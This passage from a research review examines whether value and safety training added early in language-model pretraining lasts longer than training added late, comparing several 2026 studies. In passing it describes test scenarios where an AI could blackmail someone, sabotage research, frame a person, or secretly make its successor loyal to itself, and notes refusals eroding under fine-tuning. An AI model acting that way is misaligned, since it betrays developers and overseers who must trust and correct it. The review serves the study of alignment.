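The two networks perform similarly before the chemistry stage and very differently after it, much like the language models. A small amount of early data is enough because it only has to establish the feature, which post-training can then strengthen.

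But the result depends on when pretraining stops. If it continued for longer, the network with early music would learn the shared feature too. Post-training would then fit both features to music and reduce the music error to 0, and training on chemistry would raise it to about 1, the same increase as in the network without early music. Early exposure would still leave the network better at music in the end, but it would no longer reduce forgetting.

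The published proof also has two conditions that contradict each other. One requires the music-only feature to be weaker than the shared feature in the music data, and the other requires it to be stronger. Dropping the first condition, as the example above does, solves the problem. Real networks seldom have a feature at exactly zero, so long enough post-training might build the missing one. Feng describes the theory as an illustration of a possible mechanism, not a proof about modern language models.

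### Stored apart or built upon

In this theory, the music skill lasts because the network stores it apart from what later training changes. In the linear network, an isolated feature doesn't change at all as long as later training doesn't involve it. The depth explanation predicts the opposite for isolated values, such as the boy's habit of finishing his plate.

Shared features can be safer or more vulnerable, depending on the later data. Grammar is protected because chemistry requires it at the same strength as music does, so any change would cause errors that training would correct. The other shared feature is overwritten because chemistry requires it at a different strength. Skills that depend on that feature would protect it only if the later training exercised them.

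Shared storage becomes better than separate storage at preserving a value when later training directly opposes that value. Suppose a value has a strength of 1 and later training pushes it towards 0. If the network stores the value separately and nothing else in the new data uses it, its strength falls towards 0. If instead only one-fifth of the later examples oppose the value, the other four-fifths exercise skills that need it at full strength, and all the examples use it equally, its strength settles at 0.8.

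Separate storage protects a value from unrelated training, such as when a customer fine-tunes a model on recipes. When training opposes the value, dependence protects it, as long as the same training also exercises what depends on it. Marta is in the second situation, because her firm directly opposes her honesty while her friendships continue to rely on it.

The chemistry data in these experiments don't conflict with music, and Feng notes that it is unclear how early exposure would work if later data did conflict with the skill. Storing the skill separately might then be a disadvantage, since Li and colleagues found that models that represented toxicity more distinctly were easier to make less toxic.

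It is also uncertain whether the language models stored music separately. Feng and colleagues show that early exposure preserves the skill, but they don't locate the music features in the models or remove them. Removing them and comparing the effect with that of removing a matched random set would show whether other skills had come to depend on the music features.

One of the paper's results can support either view. The researchers took a public 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been through instruction training, fine-tuned it on chemistry, and measured how much worse it became at predicting 50,000 examples from its instruction training. Among examples it had predicted equally well before the chemistry stage, it forgot those already familiar to the base model about a quarter as much as the others. Perhaps the base model had learned separate features for the familiar examples during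 pretraining. But an answer can also be familiar because it uses common phrases and grammar, in which case shared features would protect it.

Mixing two kinds of data doesn't always lead a model to store them separately. Small models trained on an even mixture of two conflicting copying tasks routed both through the same pathway, while models that learned one task early and the other late developed more separate circuits. The result may differ from that for music and web text because those mostly make different demands on a model, while the copying tasks required different answers from the same kind of input.

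### Repeating a small dataset throughout pretraining

Christina Baek and colleagues (2026) studied early exposure with much more repetition. They trained models with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, with up to 5 percent coming from a specialised set of music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. Each set had about 300 million tokens, so at 5 percent a model saw the whole set about 33 times. They then fine-tuned the model on the same set and compared it with a model that had seen the set only in fine-tuning.

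| Specialised data | Reduction in final error | Saving in pretraining | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-weight model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer tokens | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer tokens | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer tokens | 23% |

The saving is how much less pretraining a model with early exposure needed to match the best result without it. The last column compares the models with a larger one that was trained on the specialised set only during fine-tuning. On proofs, the smaller model with early exposure did better than the larger one.

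Models with early exposure saw the specialised data many more times, which could explain their advantage. But repeating the data more often in fine-tuning would not have closed the gap for the comparison models. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned them for as many passes as helped, and after about five passes their performance on unseen examples began to fall. Mixing the specialised examples with general text seems to prevent this overfitting during pretraining. Even a model that had already seen the music set 33 times overfitted less in fine-tuning than one seeing it for the first time. How much repetition helps therefore depends on how it is spread out, as it did when college students practised mathematics.

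Early exposure helped most when the rest of pretraining contained little related material. In a separate experiment on translating English into Japanese, Baek and colleagues found that seeing translations early produced a gain of about 2 percent when ordinary Japanese text made up 10 percent of pretraining, and about 5 percent when it made up 0.1 percent.

These experiments end with fine-tuning on the specialised skill, so they do not test whether that skill lasts. They do show that models with early exposure kept more of their general knowledge during fine-tuning. Baek and colleagues suggest that these models had less left to learn and so needed smaller changes. Models without early exposure remained worse at music even when replayed general text made up 10 or 20 percent of their fine-tuning data.

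### When a later start was better

Starting early was no longer best when the music set had only 30 million tokens. Baek and colleagues took a model that had trained on 180 billion tokens of general text and made music 1 percent of its next 20 billion tokens. After fine-tuning, this model was better at music than models that had seen the same set from the beginning of pretraining.

The researchers attribute this to excessive repetition in the models that started early. That can't be the whole explanation, because the late start gave the better result even when both models saw the music set about seven times before fine-tuning. The lightest early mixture was 0.1 percent of 200 billion tokens and the late one was 1 percent of 20 billion, so each included 200 million tokens of music. With a set of only 3 million tokens, the same schedule meant about 67 passes, and even the model that started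 late overfitted badly.

### Early and continuing, or early and then stopped

In both studies, "early" exposure is spread throughout pretraining, not confined to the first few billion tokens. When Feng and colleagues put all the music into pretraining, the chemistry stage begins soon after the model last trains on music. This resembles a child hearing about honesty every week until she leaves home, which is quite different from the girl spending only two years with an honest grandmother.

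The fixed-total experiment also changes more than when music training starts, because the music is scattered among other text in pretraining but comes all at once in post-training. Moving some of the music into pretraining may help because it comes earlier, because it is more spread out, or because the model learns other things alongside it. To isolate timing, researchers could mix the same amount of music equally thinly into the first, middle or last fifth of pretraining, then give every model the same post-training and chemistry training. If models retained music best when it came in the last fifth, starting early would not explain the benefit of mixing.

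The closest evidence on what happens when exposure stops comes from Constantinescu and colleagues. Their models lost almost all of their first language when they were then trained on a second without replay of the first or limits on weight changes.

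## Moving value training earlier: effects on language models' values

Two values can support opposite answers to the same question, whereas knowledge of music rarely conflicts with knowledge of chemistry. Aydin and colleagues suspect that values are also hard to add late. They think ordinary pretraining leaves a model with a mixture of characters and no settled values, and that by post-training "the window for deep, robust alignment may already have closed". Several teams have tested ideas like this by moving value-related text to different points in training.

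### Comments on 51 million documents

Minder and colleagues controlled the amount of value training most carefully. They wrote a constitution, a set of principles for an assistant, and had a language model write short first-person comments, which they call reflections, on about 51 million web documents. Each reflection considers the preceding text in light of the constitution and cites articles that apply. For example, after a page of tips for hiding income from the tax office, a reflection might explain why the assistant would not help with that. Half of the annotated text is harmful and half is ordinary.

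Reflections average 53 tokens each and total about 2.7 billion tokens, or roughly half a percent of the training data. They were spread throughout pretraining for an early model and all placed in midtraining for a late model.

The early model trained on each document and its reflection together. The late model first trained on the document alone, then processed it again in midtraining with the reflection added. On this second pass, training corrected only the model's predictions of the reflection, so that both models would learn from the same document and reflection tokens, once each.

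The reflections could also have changed how a model learned the rest of a document. To prevent this, the researchers masked each reflection so that it did not affect the text that followed, according to the late model's public description, dlab-spp's *mt 3b base*.

All the models then went through the same post-training on 300,000 short conversations. The language model that wrote the reflections also wrote the assistant's answers, following the same constitution.

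The main test of values used two-option dilemmas like the one about the fabricated drug trial. The researchers counted how often each model preferred risky options, such as those involving deception.

| | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.7 billion | 3 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 100 billion | 500 billion |
| Early model's lead over the late model on dilemmas | About 4 points | 19 points |
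| Early model's lead over a model without reflections | About 2 points | 18 points |
| Early model's lead over the late model on hard questions about the constitution | About 7 points | 14 points |

Adding the reflections late did not improve results on the dilemmas at either model size. At the larger size, the model given reflections early also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among the 16 values, while the model given them late and the models without them favoured learning and creativity.

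Total exposure can't explain these differences, because the early and late models were trained on the same tokens. The late model's slightly lower general capability at the larger size is also unlikely to explain them. Another model, trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and again in midtraining, had a similar drop in capability but did well on the dilemmas.

Several explanations remain. Minder and colleagues' midtraining takes place while the learning rate is falling, so the late model was less plastic when it trained on the reflections. The early model also learned much more after its first reflections, and its reflections were spread thinly through other text. The comparison rules out the volume of reflections as the explanation, but it can't separate the effects of when the model trained on them, how much it learned afterward, and how thinly they were spread.

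It is also unclear why the advantage grew from 4 points to 19. The larger model had nearly twice as many weights and was trained on five times as much text and presumably about five times as many reflections. Any of these differences could be responsible, and two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### The role of matching post-training

The early model's advantage on dilemmas appeared only when post-training matched the reflections. In one experiment, the researchers kept the same user requests but used the original answers instead of those that followed the constitution, and the early reflections gave no such advantage.

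Minder and colleagues call the matching step persona binding. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including one with the values in the constitution, and post-training determines whether the assistant takes on that character. The late model also received matching post-training but gained nothing on the dilemmas, so this step was not enough by itself. The late model probably had the relevant concepts, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable directions for some character traits after 0.22 percent of pretraining.

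In another experiment, the researchers traced particular principles back to pretraining. For each of five articles in the constitution, they removed every post-training conversation that cited it. On average, the early model still cited the article at 21 percent of its usual rate. A model without reflections never cited it, as expected, because it had never encountered the article. The researchers also varied the share of safety conversations in post-training from 0 to 60 percent, which made little difference to how models handled the dilemmas.

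These results suggest that an early value can remain in the model after post-training even if the assistant doesn't act on it. A developer who tested only the assistant could wrongly conclude that the value was gone.

### Do the early values last longer?

To test whether the values lasted, Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, following Feng and colleagues' method. All the models then did worse on the dilemmas and the constitution questions, but those given value training early still did better than the others.

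A lead that survives doesn't necessarily mean slower forgetting, because these early models started well ahead, unlike those in the music experiments.

Refusals of harmful requests can be compared across models that started out nearly equal. Before the chemistry training, every model complied with only about 2 percent of harmful requests on one test. Afterwards, they complied with 20 to 60 percent, and early reflections did not clearly make the refusals more durable. The refusals may have differed in strength before that training, though, since a test that every model passes can hide such differences.

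Replay worked much better. When the researchers added 3,000 of the original safety conversations to the chemistry examples, values and refusals largely recovered in every model. But replay protects a value only if whoever does the later training uses it. A customer who fine-tunes a model on chemistry may not have the original conversations or care about preserving the model's values.

### Where a late dose was enough

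Before any chemistry training, the late model refused harmful requests at least as reliably as the early one. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the reflections strengthened the refusals the model later learned in post-training.

A model's tendency to refuse seems partly separate from how it ranks values. When the researchers disabled the internal signal that drives refusals, all the models became much less likely to refuse, but those given value training early still scored higher on the dilemmas. A company that judged its value training only by refusals would have missed this benefit of starting early.

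Late training also did well in *Alignment Pretraining*, where Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models on invented news articles, research papers, film summaries and other documents about AIs that behave well under temptation. The test questions offered an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to the AI's own.

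The models had 6.9 billion weights. One trained on 5 billion tokens of these documents during pretraining and 500 million more in midtraining. Another trained on only 500 million, after midtraining, mixed with an equal amount of earlier data. After identical post-training, the first chose the misaligned option 13.2 percent of the time and the second 15.2 percent. The rates differed by only two percentage points, even though the second model saw one-eleventh as many tokens of these documents and saw them all late in training.

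Before post-training, the late documents had the larger effect, but after it, the model with documents throughout was two points ahead. The models that learned some of their music early showed a similar pattern. However, the model with documents throughout also had 11 times as much data, and the researchers did only one training run per condition, so its lead is weak evidence for starting early.

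The documents themselves mattered far more. When the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the documents throughout chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time after post-training, compared with 34 percent for a model trained without them. The improvement also lasted through further training on harmless material.

Documents about AIs behaving badly made the base model behave worse when they were spread throughout training, but after post-training it behaved better than a model that had never seen them. The harm lasted through post-training only when the researchers added the documents late. Tice and colleagues link the first result to Li and colleagues' finding that early exposure to toxic text can make toxicity easier to remove. If early learning always lasted longer, the documents that were present from the start should have done the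 most lasting harm.

### Order or content?

In an early version of their work, posted online, Tice and colleagues put all the invented documents in midtraining. A reader asked, "Is this due to data order or content?" The reader suspected content, because the documents might work largely by resembling the test questions. To check, the reader proposed fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model on the same documents, post-training it, and then seeing whether the effect lasted through more training.

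The authors replied that they planned to study how much data the effect needs and to compare pretraining with midtraining. The late dose in their revised paper is close to the first part of the reader's proposal, and its success suggests that content accounts for most of the effect. The result doesn't show whether order also matters, because the model that started early also had more data.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that content matters. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, changed the content of value training but still did it late. They tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

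| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misbehaviour on the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Assistant resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Assistant resists them and explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Assistant advises users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

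In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, which is quite unlike the test. Yet this training worked about as well as 28 times as much training on situations like the test's. Neither an early start nor a large amount of training can explain that. But the quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

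Explaining a choice connects it to other things a model has learned, such as why people object to blackmail. That may help the model apply the value in new situations. This differs from the depth explanation, though, because the value rests on other knowledge rather than supporting it.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and found that the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which supported the value, so the result doesn't show how durable the value would be under training that worked against it.

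### A strong start that disappeared

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested whether a value taught late lasts through unrelated training. They taught an 8-billion-weight Llama model to consider animal welfare, using either long documents or questions and answers, and then trained it on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. The table gives the model's average score on 26 questions about animal welfare.

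| | Taught with documents | Taught with questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before ordinary instruction training | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| After 2,500 instruction examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| After 5,000 instruction examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The document-trained model's lead shrank from 36 points to half a point, partly because the other model improved by 11 points. Ordinary instruction training can raise scores on this test by making a model better at answering questions, so the nearly equal final scores don't prove that the value was completely lost. Still, the document-trained model lost nearly 29 points in the first 2,500 examples.

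The documents gave the model 27 times as many tokens to learn from, so the higher first score may be due to the amount of text as much as its format. Either way, the additional tokens made the value stronger at first but did not make it last. Ji and colleagues found something similar when they gave models a larger number of favourable film reviews.

Both kinds of animal-welfare training came after pretraining, so the study doesn't test an early start. Brazilek and Tidmarsh still suggest that the order of training explains why their effect faded while Tice and colleagues' lasted. They say they taught values to models already trained as assistants, whereas Tice and colleagues started with base models. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh make this suggestion when discussing an experiment in which they also started with a base model. The dose is a more likely reason, since even Tice and colleagues' late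 dose was about 100 times as large.

### A best starting point that depends on the test

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, compared starting safety training at several points in pretraining. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. For the safety training, they rewrote harmful passages to explain the danger and added examples of refusals. For some models, they also inserted a special tag into harmful text. Software could later use this tag to steer the model towards safer answers.

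Three models began this training after 0, 20 or 60 percent of pretraining and continued it to the end. Until then, they saw only safe text. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout.

| Test | Best starting point |
|---|---|
| Safety of the base model's ordinary answers | 20% or 60% |
| Safety of ordinary answers after instruction training | 20% or 60% |
| Safety of ordinary answers after further training on mathematics | About 20% |
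| Safety of answers chosen with the help of the tags | 0% |
| The same, under deliberate attempts to get round refusals | 20% or 60% |
| How clearly the model separates safe from harmful text internally | 0% |

The mathematics test comes closest to measuring durability, but the paper is inconsistent about which starting point worked best. It is between 20 and 60 percent in the summary, roughly 20 percent in the results section, and 0 or 20 percent in a caption. All three include 20 percent, but they conflict on whether starting immediately is better or worse than waiting past 20 percent.

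The design also changes the amount of safety training. If safety training made up a constant share of the data once it began, a model that started it 20 percent of the way through training received four-fifths as much as one that had it from the beginning, and a model that started it at 60 percent received two-fifths. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that more safety training did not consistently produce safer models. That counts against the simplest explanation based on amount, but it doesn't isolate timing, because the models that started later also saw less harmful material and spent longer on purely safe text.

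Sam and colleagues suggest that delaying safety training may help because the model first learns language and general knowledge, which give the training a stable base. If so, starting from the first token could be too early for some values, just as a child can't learn why fraud is wrong before she understands money.

Later papers cite Sam and colleagues' study as if its results were simpler than they are. Minder and colleagues write that "earlier safety interventions produce more robust models". This fits the results on how models internally separate safe from harmful text and on the safety of answers chosen with the help of the tags, but not the tests of tagged models under deliberate attack or most of the other results. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), Baek and colleagues' paper on repeating small datasets, cites the study as evidence that behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to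 remove in post-training than behaviour learned in post-training. The February 2026 version of the study did not test this, because it compared starting points within pretraining and never taught a behaviour in post-training to see whether it was easier to remove.

### Early exposure that fades

None of these studies includes value training that starts early and then stops, like the girl's two years with her honest grandmother. Minder and colleagues trained their early model on reflections throughout pretraining, and Tice and colleagues also kept their documents in the training data to the end. Sam and colleagues varied when safety training started but never stopped it early.

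The closest case is *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, where good examples become rarer as training continues. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues invented a language of short personal profiles with five rules, one of which was that anyone named Alice must be a builder. They trained small networks on a mixture of sentences that followed the rules and sentences that broke them, then fine-tuned the networks on sentences that followed every rule.

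| Share of rule-breaking sentences in pretraining | Rule-breaking on direct tests after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | Low |
| Rising from 5% to 80% | About as low |
| 40% throughout | Higher than with a rising share |
| Falling from 80% to 5% | As high as with 80% throughout |
| 80% throughout | High |

Networks trained with a rising share of rule-breaking broke the rules more often than those with a falling share before fine-tuning, but less often after it. The total amount of rule-breaking can't explain the difference between the schedules, because it was the same in the rising, falling and constant 40 percent schedules.

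The early training therefore did not stop the networks from breaking the rules more often as rule-breaking sentences became more common. But once those sentences stopped and the good examples returned, the networks with good early training recovered more fully. This is closer to savings in relearning than to durability. The man who lies while working at a dishonest firm but becomes honest again after leaving would show the same pattern.

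Bruijns and colleagues also looked inside the networks. To follow the rule about Alice, a network has to carry her name forward to the point where it predicts her job. Networks that had mostly good examples early relied more on the first layer for this than networks trained on a constant mixture, and blocking the connection there increased their rule-breaking more. The first layer also settles earliest in training, so perhaps the early examples had a lasting effect on a part of the network that later training changed less.

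These networks are tiny and trained repeatedly on only 1,200 sentences, and following a rule about builders is very different from being honest. The good examples also never disappeared completely. Even so, the experiment comes closer than the larger ones to teaching a value early and then training against it.

### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in much more than when value training starts.

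| Study | Onset | Amount of value training | Spread | Later training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Start of pretraining, or midtraining | Equal, about 2.7 billion tokens in the larger run | Throughout, or all in midtraining | Matching conversations, then chemistry | Early start better on dilemmas, late start at least as good for refusals |
| Tice and colleagues | Start of pretraining, or after midtraining | 5.5 billion or 0.5 billion tokens | Throughout, or all at the end | Standard post-training | 13.2% or 15.2% misaligned |
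| Sam and colleagues | After 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining | Less with a later start | From the start point to the end of pretraining | Instruction training, then mathematics | Best start depends on the test |
| Bruijns and colleagues | Good examples mostly early, or mostly late | Equal | Gradually rarer, or gradually more common | Fine-tuning on good examples | Good early examples gave better recovery |
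| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | After pretraining | 5.12 million or 0.19 million tokens | All at once | Up to 5,000 unrelated examples | Lead fell from 36 points to less than 1 |
| Kutasov and colleagues | After pretraining | 3 million to 85 million tokens | All at once | Reinforcement learning for harmlessness, in some experiments | Reasons worked better than actions alone |

The results conflict most between Minder and colleagues, whose late reflections did not improve results on the dilemmas, and Tice and colleagues, whose late documents worked nearly as well as a much larger early dose. Model size doesn't explain the difference. If starting early mattered more in larger models, it should have mattered most in Tice and colleagues' models, which were more than twice the size of Minder and colleagues' largest.

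A better explanation is how closely the training resembled the test. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents for each of 2,671 test questions, describing AIs in similar situations. Minder and colleagues used reflections on ordinary web pages, which were not aimed at the test dilemmas. Late training may be enough to prepare a model for familiar situations, but it may need broader training for unfamiliar ones.

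This explanation has limits. Tice and colleagues also tested their models on 1,503 textbook-based questions for which they had written no documents. Including documents throughout training still cut the base model's misaligned answers on these questions from 40 to 6 percent, so the model had not just memorised answers, although these questions share a format and many themes with the ones the documents covered. Minder and colleagues' late reflections also hardly helped with questions about the constitution itself, even though they cite it directly. Kutasov and colleagues' advice came late and looked nothing like the test, yet it worked. But their model was already a capable assistant, so it may have been better able to apply general reasons to new situations.

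The kind of test also matters. Refusing a harmful request is a fairly narrow behaviour, and post-training usually includes direct examples of it. Choosing between truthfulness and care in an unfamiliar dilemma requires a model to apply its values more broadly. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on situations like those in their test raised the score but did not improve behaviour in a wider audit. Researchers who use only tests close to the training data could therefore conclude that late training is enough, even if it has fixed only a narrow problem.

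Late value training has an advantage in any test run soon after it, because it is more recent. This probably contributed to the strong effect of late documents on Tice and colleagues' base models, and it may explain the late model's reliable refusals in Minder and colleagues' experiments. The advantage should shrink as more training follows, as it did when Tice and colleagues post-trained their models. Comparisons can therefore favour different starting points depending on how much training comes between the last value training and the test, even if the underlying effect of starting early is the same.

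Spread is harder to assess because it changes together with onset in both studies, as it did in the music experiments. Some of the 19 points for Minder and colleagues' early model may come from the kind of spacing that helped students remember mathematics.
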